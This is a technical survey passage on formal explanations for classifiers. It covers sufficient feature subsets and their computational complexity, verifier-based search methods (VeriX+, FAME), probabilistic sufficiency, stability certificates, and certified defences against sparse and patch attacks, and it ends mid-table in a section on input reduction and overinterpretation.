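In *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro study conditions that guarantee a class for every input that meets them, instead of explaining one prediction. For example, a bank's classifier might approve every applicant who has a stable job and has either both debt and a good credit history or neither. Checking such a condition takes very little memory for a perceptron, which, like the toy classifier, compares a weighted sum with a threshold. For multilayer networks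 the problem is coNP-complete, so a violation is easy to confirm, but proving that none exists may be hard. Deciding whether the condition is also as general as possible is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the counterpart of Σ₂ᵖ.

Both results also hold for binary decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees with shared branches. This is surprising because it is easy to check whether a fixed subset of features guarantees a diagram's prediction. A program follows the diagram from the top and checks whether the other class is still reachable. The difficulty comes from conditions that compare features, such as debt and credit history.

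### VeriX+ and FAME

VeriX+, which Min Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces the number of checks by testing features in blocks. It splits the remaining features in half and uses an exact verifier to check whether the whole first half can vary at once without changing the prediction. If so, one check has settled many features; if not, VeriX+ splits that half again. This is sound because each check covers the joint effect of the block. According to Boumazouza and colleagues, this gives the same result as deleting features one by one.

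The order of the features still affects both the size of the subset and the running time. A good order puts irrelevant features first, but nobody knows in advance which those are. Izza and Marques-Silva ordered pixels by their LIME scores, which worked poorly. Many pixels that LIME ranked highly were not in the final explanation, and some low-scoring pixels were.

FAME avoids the need for a fixed order by using an incomplete verifier that returns numbers instead of a yes or no. For each rival class, the verifier computes a linear upper bound on how far that class's score can exceed the score of the predicted class. This bound gives each rival class a budget, which is the amount of ground the predicted class can afford to lose. It also gives each feature a cost, which is the most ground the predicted class can lose when that feature moves. A set A of features can be freed together if

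(sum of the costs of the features in A) ≤ budget, for every rival class.

In the toy classifier, the score at (1,1,1) is 2.5 above the decision threshold, and freeing a, b or c can lower it by at most 2, 1 or 1 respectively. Freeing b and c together can lower the score by at most 2, so the prediction can't change, but freeing a and b can lower it by 3, which is enough to change the prediction. The test is exact here because the score is linear. In a deep network, the bounds are loose, so the test may reject sets of features that could be freed without changing the prediction.

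Choosing the largest set of features that stays within the limit is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a traveller packs as many items as a weight limit allows. With more than two classes there are several limits, and the exact solution is slow to compute. FAME uses a shortcut that calculates the largest share of any one limit each feature would use, then repeatedly adds the feature for which this share is smallest. In a single round, this came within nine features of the exact solution on average and was 9 to 12 times faster.

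One round frees too few features, because the verifier's bounds become loose when every pixel may move. FAME therefore also computes bounds for inputs in which only a limited number of additional features change, and frees a batch of at most that number. It then recomputes the bounds and repeats. When no batch can be freed, it tests the remaining features one by one. The resulting subset is sufficient, but it may not be minimal, because the bounds can be too loose to prove that a feature can be freed. To get a minimal subset, Boumazouza and colleagues use attacks to identify features that must stay fixed and then run VeriX+ on the rest.

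They compared the methods on MNIST digits and on GTSRB, a set of traffic sign photographs. The brightness of each free pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.05 on MNIST and 0.01 on GTSRB. The table gives the average number of features that stay fixed and the average time per image.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 (14 s) | 225 (9 s) | 224 (14 s) |
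| MNIST, convolutional | 160 (57 s) | 122 (6 s) | 114 (34 s) |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 (56 s) | 333 (5 s) | 333 (9 s) |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 (185 s) | 322 (7 s) | 322 (138 s) |

FAME is faster throughout, but it does not always find smaller subsets. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, the average subset size rose from 313 to 333. Oddly, a single round on that network gave an average of 243, fewer than repeated rounds did. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, FAME alone found smaller subsets than VeriX+, even though only VeriX+ guarantees a minimal subset, so the difference between minimal and minimum matters in practice.

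### What the sizes show

With VeriX+, 36% of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image had to stay fixed to guarantee the prediction of the fully connected network, and 20% for the convolutional one, even though the others could change in brightness by at most 0.05. With both methods combined, the shares were 29% and 14%. Because a change of 0.05 is hardly visible, the sizes of these fixed sets reflect the network's sensitivity to small changes at least as much as they reflect which strokes identify a digit.

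These averages cover only the non-robust images in each sample of 100, meaning those whose prediction can change when every pixel is allowed to vary. For the other images, the empty set is sufficient, so including them would lower the averages. Smaller sufficient subsets may also exist for the non-robust images, because neither method searches for the smallest one.

Even with these qualifications, the figures suggest that a small visible part of an image will rarely guarantee the prediction when the other pixels can take any value. The minimum subset in that case is at least as large as when each of the other pixels can change by at most 0.05. Changes that small cannot close the gaps in a 3 to make an 8, but arbitrary values can. Some of the large subsets found under the 0.05 limit therefore result from flaws in the network, while without that limit even a perfect classifier would often need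 many pixels.

Contrastive sets can be large too. Izza and Marques-Silva searched for minimal ones by testing blocks of pixels on 30 processors at once. In a convolutional MNIST network with changes of up to 0.15, the sets contained 572 pixels on average and took about 16 minutes each to find. In a small fully connected network with changes of up to 0.08, the average was 66 pixels. If any one pixel in a minimal set is fixed, changing the others within the allowed limit cannot change the prediction. Fixing that pixel may still not protect the image, because other contrastive sets may not include it.

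Exact methods can fail on deeper networks. Boumazouza and colleagues also tested a network from the verification competition with five convolutional layers, which classifies the 1,024-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on every attempt. A single round of FAME freed only 5.5 pixels on average, because the bounds were too loose. Repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes, which left more than half the image fixed even though the free pixels could change by at most 2/255. The complete procedure freed fewer pixels on average, 241, although its last step can only free more, so the two averages probably cover different images.

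### Searching in a smaller network

FAME reduces the computation each check needs by using looser bounds. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the network smaller by merging hidden units that behave alike, such as units whose outputs are all close to 1, and bounds the error this introduces. The smaller network outputs a range for each class that always contains the original network's score. If the predicted class's range lies entirely above the others, the subset is sufficient for the original network too.

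If the ranges overlap, the subset may still be sufficient. The program takes a possible counterexample from the reduced network and runs it through the original. If the original prediction changes, the feature must stay fixed. Otherwise the merging produced the counterexample, so the program splits some of the merged units and tries again.

In an example from the paper, a small network has three features, and only the third is fixed. When three hidden units are merged into one, the possible scores are 4 to 28 for the first class and 17 to 59 for the second, which is the predicted class. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that the third feature is sufficient. Merging only two of the units narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that it is.

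With enough time, the method finds the same minimal subset as one-by-one deletion in the original network. The table shows how much faster it finds that subset, and how large the subsets still are when the time limit expires.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish, original network | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Time to finish, with merging | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
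| Time limit | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Size at the limit, original network | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Size at the limit, with merging | 204 | 308 | 231 |

Merging reduces the computation time by 36% to 56%, but processing a traffic sign image still takes almost three hours. Stopping early preserves the guarantee, because the subset is sufficient at every stage and only shrinks.

The same study also shows that a subset can't be assumed sufficient unless it has been verified. Anchors and SIS, two popular methods, look for sufficient subsets by testing a sample of inputs. Of the subsets that Anchors produced, 25% were sufficient on MNIST, 17% on GTSRB and 3% on CIFAR-10. SIS did worse on all three, and none of its subsets were sufficient on CIFAR-10. Anchors took about a second per image or less, whereas guaranteeing sufficiency takes much more computing time.

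### Networks trained to output a sufficient subset

The methods described so far search for a subset after training. Bassan and colleagues, in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train the network to produce one along with its prediction. A second output gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the subset. During training, the program keeps these features, changes the others and runs the network again. It then minimises

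loss = (error on the original input) + λ · (disagreement between the two predictions) + ξ · (sum of the feature scores).

The second term rewards subsets that keep the prediction, and the third rewards small subsets. The weights λ and ξ set how much each of these terms counts. To train for distance-restricted sufficiency, the program uses an attack to change the unselected features, searching within the permitted distance for the values that most disrupt the prediction.

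The table gives the results for changes of up to 0.12 per pixel value. "Survived attack" is the share of subsets for which an attack on the other features failed to change the prediction. The last column compares the network's accuracy with that of an ordinary network.

| Dataset | Share of features in the subset | Survived attack | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 points |
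| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 points |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 points |

Finding a subset now takes a tiny fraction of a second. On MNIST, a subset contains only about 11 pixels, whereas FAME and VeriX+ had to fix 114 to 280 while allowing much smaller changes to the rest. But the networks are different, and the evidence comes from attacks instead of proofs. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded against almost one subset in five. SIS subsets for an ordinary MNIST network survived the attack 98% of the time, but the verifier in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* found only 22% of SIS subsets on MNIST to be sufficient. The two studies used different networks, so the gap does not measure how weak the attack is, but it is a reason not to assume that a subset is sufficient because it survived.

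The subsets might also be small because training against attacks on nearly all the pixels is very close to ordinary training on attacked examples, which can make a network invariant to such changes. At any input where the network is invariant, every subset of the pixels is sufficient, including the empty set, so the 11 pixels might have little to do with the prediction. Testing the same networks with random pixels fixed, or with none fixed, would show how much the selected pixels contribute.

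Other results in the paper also suggest that a subset can pass the test without being informative. When training always replaced the unselected pixels with black, the MNIST subsets averaged 24% of the pixels, and 96.5% of the subsets kept the prediction. When Bassan and colleagues reduced the reward for small subsets almost to zero, the share of selected pixels settled at 50%. They believe the selection hardly changed from its random starting point because an arbitrary half of the pixels was probably enough to keep the prediction.

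The text experiments used the language model BERT, with its mask symbol as the filler. The subsets contained 29% of the words in film reviews and kept the prediction in 98% of cases. For natural language inference, the figures were 39% and 96%. These subsets are filler-sufficient at best, since other words in the masked positions might still change the prediction.

The trained networks therefore provide no proof that a subset is sufficient or minimal. If a network is small enough to verify, a verifier can decide whether a proposed subset is sufficient with one check, instead of the hundreds needed to find a sufficient subset by deletion.

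## Guarantees for most completions, and votes over random parts of the input

A single odd completion is enough to disqualify a set of features as sufficient, which is one reason why sufficient subsets tend to be large. Probabilistic sufficiency tolerates some exceptions. A set S of features is δ-sufficient for the prediction on x if the prediction stays the same with probability at least δ when the features in S keep their values and the others take random ones:

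Pr( f(z) = f(x), given that z_S = x_S ) ≥ δ.

In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) call such a set δ-relevant and treat all completions as equally likely. When δ = 1, this is the same as the worst-case definition.

Keeping only b = 1 from the toy input (1,1,1) leaves four completions, with scores of −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Three of the four are positive, so {b} is δ-sufficient for any δ up to 0.75, even though it does not guarantee the prediction. The toy classifier labels five of its eight possible inputs positive, so the empty set is δ-sufficient for any δ up to 0.625. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore accept an explanation with no features. A given δ is easier to meet when the predicted class is more common among random inputs.

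Allowing exceptions can shorten an explanation. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, describe a decision tree with three features, two of which must stay fixed to guarantee a particular prediction. Fixing just one of these two preserves the prediction in 15 of 16 completions, which is enough for a threshold of δ = 0.93.

### Why exceptions make the search harder

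A program can show that a set is not sufficient by finding one completion that changes the prediction. But one such completion does not show whether more than 90% of completions leave the prediction unchanged. In the worst case, the program has to count completions, and 700 free yes/no features have 2^700 of them. Deciding whether at least a given share of cases has some property is a problem in the class called PP.

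Finding a smallest δ-sufficient set means searching through subsets and counting completions for each candidate. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a δ-sufficient set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete when the classifier is a logical circuit and δ is at least ½ but below 1. The NP part corresponds to the search and the PP part to the count. The worst-case version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for neural networks. Seinosuke Toda proved that a machine able to solve PP problems instantly could solve every problem in Σ₂ᵖ in polynomial time, and few researchers expect the reverse to be true.

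In practice, sampling can replace the count. It fails only when the true share is very close to δ, where the difference rarely matters. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also study a version that accepts either answer for sets whose share falls in a gap just below δ. This removes the difficulty of counting, but finding a small set remains hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can always find a set whose size is within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any number above zero. No set has more than d features, so for small α this rules out even a guarantee that would be almost worthless.

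Looking only for very short explanations doesn't help much. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, which reviews these results, notes that the problem is W[2]-hard in the size of the set, even for monotone networks and δ = 1. Trying every set of k features takes about d^k checks, and W[2]-hardness means that the exponent of d probably has to grow with k for any method.

### Decision trees

In a decision tree, a program can easily count the completions that get the right prediction by working out how many reach each leaf and adding the counts for the leaves with that prediction. Finding a minimal set of features to fix is still hard, because fixing more features can lower the share of completions that get the right prediction. The toy classifier shows this at the input (0,1,1), which it labels positive with a score of 0.5.

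| Fixed features | Share of completions that stay positive |
|---|---|
| None | 5/8 |
| a | 1/4 |
| b | 3/4 |
| c | 3/4 |
| a and b | 1/2 |
| a and c | 1/2 |
| b and c | 1 |
| a, b and c | 1 |

The value a = 0 counts against the positive class, so fixing it reduces the share from 5/8 to 1/4. As a result, the deletion algorithm, which frees one feature at a time and needs only one pass in the worst-case setting, can return a larger set than necessary. Suppose that δ is 0.6 and the algorithm tries b, c and a in that order. Freeing b would leave a share of 1/2, so b stays fixed, and c stays fixed for the same reason. The algorithm then frees a and returns {b, c}, although the empty set is enough because its share of 5/8 exceeds δ.

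A second pass would correct this mistake, but repeated passes do not always help. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three features in which the tree predicts the positive class unless exactly two features equal 1. At (1,1,1), freeing any single feature reduces the share of positive completions to 1/2, while freeing all three gives 5/8.

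Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimal δ-sufficient set for every decision tree and every δ. Finding a minimum set is hard for each fixed δ, including 1. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, shows that even roughly approximating the minimum size is hard, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Under this assumption, for example, no polynomial-time algorithm can always distinguish a tree with n features in which some set of at most n^0.1 features is 90%-sufficient from one in which every 10%-sufficient set has at least n − n^0.1 features.

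Arenas and colleagues show that minimal sets are tractable for monotone trees, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a positive prediction negative. For a positive prediction, a program can first free all features with the value 0, since those values can only count against the prediction. After that, freeing a feature can only lower the share of completions that keep the prediction, so one pass of the deletion algorithm is enough. Both minimal and minimum sets are tractable for trees in which every branch shares only a few features with the rest of the tree. For other trees, general-purpose logic solvers can handle some practical cases.

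Izza and colleagues settle for locally minimal sets, from which no single feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee. A program can find one in polynomial time for decision trees, and in their experiments most of these sets were also minimal.

*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) had earlier changed the definition instead. It limits the probability that a random input both agrees with x on S and gets a different prediction. Fixing more features never raises this probability, so the deletion algorithm works again. But a set can then meet the limit just because few inputs agree with x on it. For example, a random input agrees with x on seven yes/no features with probability 1/128, so any seven such features satisfy a limit of 1%, whatever the classifier does.

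Averaging over inputs also restores the missing property. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines a global version in which x is random too, and proves that fixing another feature never lowers the average share. For the toy classifier, the average is 53% with nothing fixed and 81% with feature a fixed, even though fixing a lowers the share at (0,1,1). A greedy deletion algorithm then finds a minimal set in polynomial time, for decision trees with independent features and for any fast-running model if the distribution is a stored dataset. This set shows which features matter to the classifier overall, but doesn't explain any single prediction. For neural networks and tree ensembles, finding a minimal set for one prediction remains NP-hard even with a stored dataset.

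### Which completions to count

The share also depends on the distribution of completions. In the earlier example where a and c are both 0 in 80% of the inputs with b = 1, keeping b preserves the positive prediction in 20% of cases instead of 75%.

For images, treating all completions as equally likely is a poor choice because nearly all of them look like static around the kept pixels. A prediction that stays the same when the other pixels are static may change when they come from a different photograph. The program can avoid this problem by counting only stored real images that agree with x on the kept pixels, but a handful of pixels may exclude every image except x itself, in which case the share of completions that keep the prediction is 100% for any classifier.

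### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced the best-known sampling method. An anchor is a rule, such as the presence of certain words in a review, under which the classifier nearly always makes the same prediction. The method runs the classifier on random inputs that satisfy the rule and estimates how often the prediction stays the same, without needing access to the classifier's internals. The resulting guarantee holds with high probability.

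This share is called the rule's precision. Izza and colleagues point out that the definition of δ-sufficiency uses the same quantity, and that the two differ mainly in their assumptions about sampling. Anchors can use whatever distribution the program samples from, while the theorems usually assume that all completions are equally likely.

*Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an earlier paper by the same researchers, considers coverage and effort as well as precision. Coverage is how often people think they can predict the model from its explanations, and effort is how hard they find it to do so. A rule that lists every word of a review is perfectly precise but covers almost no other review. In a user study, people with anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely and with less effort than people who had linear explanations or none.

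Few anchors passed the verifier in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, but the verifier's test is stricter than what the method aims for. An anchor can keep the prediction for 99% of completions and still fail the test, so the result doesn't show whether the anchors achieved the method's aim.

### Restoring parts of the original input

Another test restores content from the original input instead of inventing new content. It starts from an explanation, here a set of features kept while all others are set to zero, and returns some of the zeroed features to their original values. The kept set is hard-stable with radius r if restoring up to r features never changes the prediction. Xue and colleagues call this incremental stability. In their example, restoring one patch of a masked image changed the prediction from goldfish to axolotl.

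Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, define soft stability by a rate instead. The stability rate τ_r is the share of ways to restore up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged. Hard stability is the case τ_r = 1. In one of their examples, a vision transformer recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from the patches LIME selected, but adding three more patches changed its answer to "coral reef".

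In the toy classifier, keeping {b} from (1,1,1) and setting the rest to 0 gives a score of −0.5. Of the three ways to restore at most one feature (none, a or c), only restoring none keeps the prediction negative, so {b} is not hard-stable and τ_1 is 1/3. Keeping {a} gives a score of 0.5, and restoring b or c can only raise it, so {a} is hard-stable at every radius.

Stability is weaker than sufficiency in two respects. First, it compares later predictions with the prediction for the kept set, not with the original prediction, so a set that leads to the wrong class can still be stable. Xue and colleagues therefore check separately that the kept set reproduces the original prediction. Second, stability covers only the addition of content from the same input. The prediction for a set of goldfish patches might stay the same however much of the original photograph is restored, but change against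 a different background.

Even so, there are too many cases to check one by one. If an image has 196 patches and the explanation keeps 49, there are 529,544 ways to restore up to three patches and about 10^15 ways to restore up to ten.

### Multiplicative smoothing

Xue and colleagues obtain hard certificates by building a new classifier from the old one. Their method, multiplicative smoothing, makes copies of the input, keeping each feature with probability λ and otherwise setting it to zero. The new classifier averages the old one's class probabilities over these copies.

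Restoring one feature makes a difference only in the copies where that feature survives, which are a share λ of the total. A class probability lies between 0 and 1, so it changes by at most 1 in those copies and by at most λ on average. Restoring r features can therefore lower the leading class by at most λr and raise its closest rival by the same amount. If the leading class is ahead by a gap g, the certified radius is

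r = g / (2λ).

The gap cannot exceed 1, so the radius cannot exceed 1/(2λ). This limit is one feature for λ = 1/2, two for λ = 1/4 and four for λ = 1/8. A larger radius requires a classifier that works with less of the input.

If the features survived independently, an exact average over n features would take 2^n runs. But the proof only requires that each feature survive with probability λ, and it allows any dependence between features. Xue and colleagues in effect give each feature a fixed position on a circle and keep the features inside a window that covers a fraction λ of it. Moving the window around the circle in 64 steps produces 64 masks. The average over these masks is exact, so the certificate has no sampling error, unlike certificates from smoothing with Gaussian noise.

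They tested the method on ImageNet photographs divided into 64 patches, using the quarter that SHAP ranked highest as the explanation. When they attacked the smoothed vision transformer directly, the radii they found often reached about 32 patches, half the image, while even λ = 1/8 allows no certified radius above four patches. Failed attacks don't prove stability, but the difference suggests that the certificates greatly understate it. Certified radii were larger for removing unselected patches from the complete image than for adding patches to the explanation, because the classifier sees more of the image in the first case and is more confident. Smoothing reduced accuracy sharply for ResNet50 and less for the two transformers they tested.

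### Certificates from 150 samples

Jin and colleagues estimate the stability rate of the original classifier by sampling. Their program picks N random ways of restoring up to r features, runs the classifier on each and records the share of unchanged predictions. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true average, gives the number of samples needed. For an error of at most t, with a probability of at most η that the error is larger,

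N ≥ ln(2/η) / (2t²).

With t and η both at 0.1, this is ln(20)/0.02, or about 149.8, so 150 samples are enough. If the prediction stays the same in 140 of them, the estimated rate is 93%, and the true rate is at least 83% with 90% confidence. The required number of samples does not depend on the size of the network or the number of features.

The paper also offers a sampled certificate for hard stability, which applies when the prediction stays the same for every sample. At the same settings it needs only 22 samples, since 0.9^22 is just below 0.1. Despite its name, the certificate does not rule out additions that change the prediction. Even 150 unanimous samples establish only that at most about 1.5% of the possible additions do so, with 90% confidence. In the example with 196 patches, that allows about 8,000 exceptions among additions of up to three patches.

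| Certificate | What it establishes | Classifier | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative smoothing | No addition of up to r features changes the prediction | Smoothed | 64 |
| Sampled, soft | The stability rate is within 0.1 of the estimate, with 90% confidence | Any | 150 |
| Sampled, "hard" | At most 10% of additions change the prediction, with 90% confidence | Any | 22 |

Sampling also gives little weight to small additions. Of the ways to restore up to three patches, 98% restore exactly three, so the sample would almost never reveal a patch that changes the prediction only when restored alone. Jin and colleagues mention a stricter alternative that measures the rate separately for each number of restored features and reports the lowest.

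In experiments with 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,653 tweets, the sampled certificates remained informative at radii where multiplicative smoothing could prove nothing. Judged by these certificates, LIME and SHAP produced more stable explanations for image classifiers than gradient-based methods did, and every method did better than a random selection of patches. The differences between methods were much less clear for RoBERTa, the language model, and smoothing was competitive there at small radii if λ was as low as 1/8.

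A sampled certificate applies to more additions because it allows some of them to fail. Jin and colleagues describe their guarantees as stronger, but this compares different claims. A sampled certificate is useful for judging whether an explanation is usually stable, but unsuitable against an adversary who can choose which patches to reveal. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that statistical certificates may be insufficient where the stakes are high.

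A little smoothing can still help. Jin and colleagues prove that smoothing multiplies the gap between a lower bound on the stability rate and 100% by λ, so a bound of 80% becomes 90% at λ = 1/2. A higher bound does not guarantee a higher stability rate, but the rate generally rose in their experiments, most clearly for the ResNets. Accuracy fell only slightly at this level of smoothing.

### Votes over random parts

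Predictions from small parts of an input can also certify invariance to changes in the whole input. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, use this to defend against attackers who can change a few pixels to any value. Their method removes most of the pixels at random, classifies the rest, repeats this many times and returns the class with the most votes.

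Suppose that an image has d pixels, each random part keeps k of them, and an attacker alters ρ pixels. A part that contains no altered pixel is the same as before the attack, so its vote cannot change. The number of parts that avoid all altered pixels is C(d − ρ, k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. The probability that a random part contains at least one altered pixel is therefore

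Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k).

For a digit of 784 pixels, with 45 kept and 5 altered, the probability of avoiding all five is

(739/784) · (738/783) · (737/782) · (736/781) · (735/780) ≈ 0.744,

so Δ is about 0.256. The attack can take at most 25.6% of the votes from the leading class. If that class had more than 75.6%, it still has a majority afterwards, and the prediction is certified against any change to any five pixels. As with smoothing by noise, the certificate holds with a chosen probability.

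The certificate requires the underlying classifier to recognise a digit consistently from 6% of its pixels. Keeping fewer pixels allows larger certificates, since a unanimous vote can certify at most 11 altered pixels when 45 are kept and at most 26 when 20 are kept. But a classifier that sees fewer pixels is less likely to reach the required majority. The masking objection is weaker here than in tests of ordinary networks, because developers can train the classifier on the same kind of partial images it will vote on.

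Levine and Feizi report median certificates of 8 pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet, compared with 4 and 1 for a method that replaces pixels with random noise instead of removing them. Against actual attacks on MNIST, their method withstood changes to 31 pixels on the median image, compared with 22 for the best earlier defence, with a loss of about 2.3% in accuracy.

Voting keeps the prediction the same under any change to a few features, including changes that should alter it. Suppose again that the correct label for the toy inputs depends only on a, and that each random part contains one of the three features. Changing a affects only a third of the parts. If every vote at (1,1,1) is for the positive class, the certificate guarantees that the prediction stays positive when a changes, so the classifier is provably wrong at (0,1,1). Text has the same problem when the label depends on a single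 word such as "not". If each part contains a tenth of the words, 90% of the votes come from parts without that word. Voting therefore suits inputs in which the evidence is spread over many features, such as images of handwritten digits.

### Patches

A sticker on a road sign changes every pixel in one compact area. In these studies, a typical patch is 32 by 32 pixels and covers 2% of a 224-by-224 image. Voting over random sets of scattered pixels gives no useful protection against such a patch, because each set could contain at most 33 of the image's 50,176 pixels if it is to avoid all 1,024 altered pixels more than half the time.

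Compact parts work much better. Suppose each part is a vertical band 19 columns wide that wraps around from the right edge to the left. The band shows 8.5% of the image and touches the patch in 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of its 224 possible positions. The program can evaluate all 224 bands, so it doesn't need to sample them. A class with more than 162 votes keeps its majority wherever the patch is. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) examines similar vote counts for a weaker requirement, that the correct class stay among the top k.

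Other defences hide part of the image and classify the rest. A program moves a mask over the image in steps small enough that, for any possible patch, at least one mask position covers it completely. The program raises an alarm if any prediction for a masked image differs from the prediction for the complete image. Suppose the classifier labels an unaltered photograph correctly under every mask. If an attacker then adds a patch, one of the masks hides it completely, so the classifier still labels that masked image correctly. A wrong prediction for the complete image would differ from that label and set off the alarm. The certificate therefore applies the retention requirement directly, with the masks as the stated list of removals.

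*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compares defences that detect attacks. The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs that each defence classified correctly and certified against a patch covering 2% of the image.

| Defence | Vision transformer | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++ | 45.5% | 57.8% |
| Three other earlier defences | 64.9% | 55.9% |
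| HiCert | 70.1% | 73.6% |

HiCert, the paper's method, also certifies some photographs whose masked versions get different labels. Users can set its threshold to certify more images or to raise fewer false alarms. Voting and masking both remain in use, and *MRCert* (2026) takes a recent defence of each type as a baseline.

A detection certificate is a weaker guarantee than a majority-vote certificate, because the system may respond to an attack by giving no usable answer. Detection also produces false alarms on unaltered images. If a defence raises an alarm whenever its predictions for masked versions of an image disagree, 64.9% certified accuracy means that the other 35.1% of unaltered images are either misclassified or trigger an alarm.

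## Predictions that survive when the needed content is gone

A patch defence hides a small part of a photograph and leaves most of the object in view, so the prediction should stay the same. But when researchers remove the content that the correct answer depends on, classifiers often still keep their prediction, and sometimes become more confident in it.

### Cutting a question down to one word

Feng and colleagues arrived at the one-word question "did" by a procedure they call input reduction. It measures the importance of a word by how much confidence the model loses without it:

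importance of xᵢ = f_y(x) − f_y(x without xᵢ),

where f_y is the probability of the original prediction y. The program deletes the least important word, measures the importance of the others again, and continues for as long as the prediction stays the same. A more thorough version also tries deleting other unimportant words at each step, and it finds even shorter texts.

They applied it to three tasks whose inputs have two parts, and shortened only one part. For reading comprehension and questions about photographs, they shortened the question and left the passage or photograph intact. For natural language inference, they shortened the hypothesis and left the premise intact. The shortest texts that kept the prediction averaged 2.3 words for both question tasks and 1.5 words for the hypotheses. The models' confidence fell slightly on the two text tasks and rose on the questions about photographs.

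Feng and colleagues then gave people examples that the models had answered correctly in both full and shortened form. The table shows people's scores (F1 for reading comprehension, accuracy for the other tasks).

| Task | Full text | Shortened text |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Inference, correct label "entailment" | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| Inference, correct label "neutral" | 55.4 | 52.7 |
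| Inference, correct label "contradiction" | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| Questions about photographs | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The evidence is strongest for entailment and reading comprehension. It is weak for the neutral pairs, where people did almost as well on the fragments as on the full text, perhaps because "neutral" is a reasonable label when almost no content remains.

In one example, the model goes wrong at the first deletion. A passage names the practice grounds of two football teams, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The program first deletes "Broncos", after which nobody can tell which team the question is about. The model still answers with the Broncos' ground at a confidence of about 0.9, and keeps doing so as the program cuts the question down to "Where did practice Super?"

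Feng and colleagues attribute these predictions to overconfidence, because ordinary training never requires a model to be unsure about a meaningless input. Versions of the reading model saved earlier in training behaved the same way, so training for too long does not explain the behavior. Shared cues in the data may also contribute, since an inference model with a different design made the same prediction 81.3% of the time when given shortened hypotheses.

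As a remedy, they continued training on the usual examples plus shortened ones, and rewarded high entropy on the shortened ones. High entropy means that the model spreads its probability evenly over the classes, which is the closest an ordinary classifier can come to abstaining. Accuracy on complete inputs hardly changed. The shortest questions that kept the prediction grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words in reading comprehension, but only from 1.5 to 2.2 words in inference. Adding randomly shortened texts instead did not help.

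A model can be under-sensitive and over-sensitive at once. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) deleted the 40% of words that mattered least to one neural essay scorer's predictions, and the scores changed by less than 1%. Yet adding three words to a 350-word essay could change its predicted score by 50%.

### Sufficient input subsets

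A program can delete words but not pixels, so the same search on images needs a filler. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set S of features for which

f(x_S) ≥ τ.

Here f is the model's confidence in its decision, τ is a chosen threshold, and x_S is the input with every feature outside S replaced by its average value in the data. This is a filler-sufficient subset with an added condition on confidence.

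There are too many subsets to try them all, so the program uses backward selection:

1. Start with all features, and mask the one whose loss leaves the confidence highest.
2. Repeat with the remaining features until all of them are masked, keeping a list of the order.
3. Restore features one at a time, beginning with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches τ. The restored features are the first subset.
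4. Mask that subset for good and start again with the other features. Stop when they no longer reach τ together.

The program keeps masking features after the confidence falls below τ, because the confidence can recover as more are masked. No single feature can be dropped from a subset the search returns, but a smaller subset may exist among the combinations it did not try.

For the toy classifier at (1,1,1), let the filler be 0 and the threshold be a positive score. The program masks b, then c, then a. Restoring a alone gives a score of 0.5, so {a} is the first subset. With a masked, b and c together also give 0.5, so {b, c} is the second. These are also the two minimal sufficient subsets in the strict sense, because 0 is the worst value for every feature of this input.

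The result is different when masked features are replaced with their averages. If each feature equals 1 in half of the data, a fully masked input already scores 0.5, and the program returns no subset. Carter and colleagues accept this because a decision the model reaches even for the average input is a kind of default that no particular feature explains.

### Pixels that mean nothing to people

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied backward selection to photographs. On the small images of CIFAR-10, three kinds of network needed fewer than 5% of the pixels, on average, to reach 99% confidence. The researchers then kept 5% of each image, about 51 of its 1,024 pixels, and set the rest to zero. The table gives results for one network, ResNet20.

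| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 92.5% |
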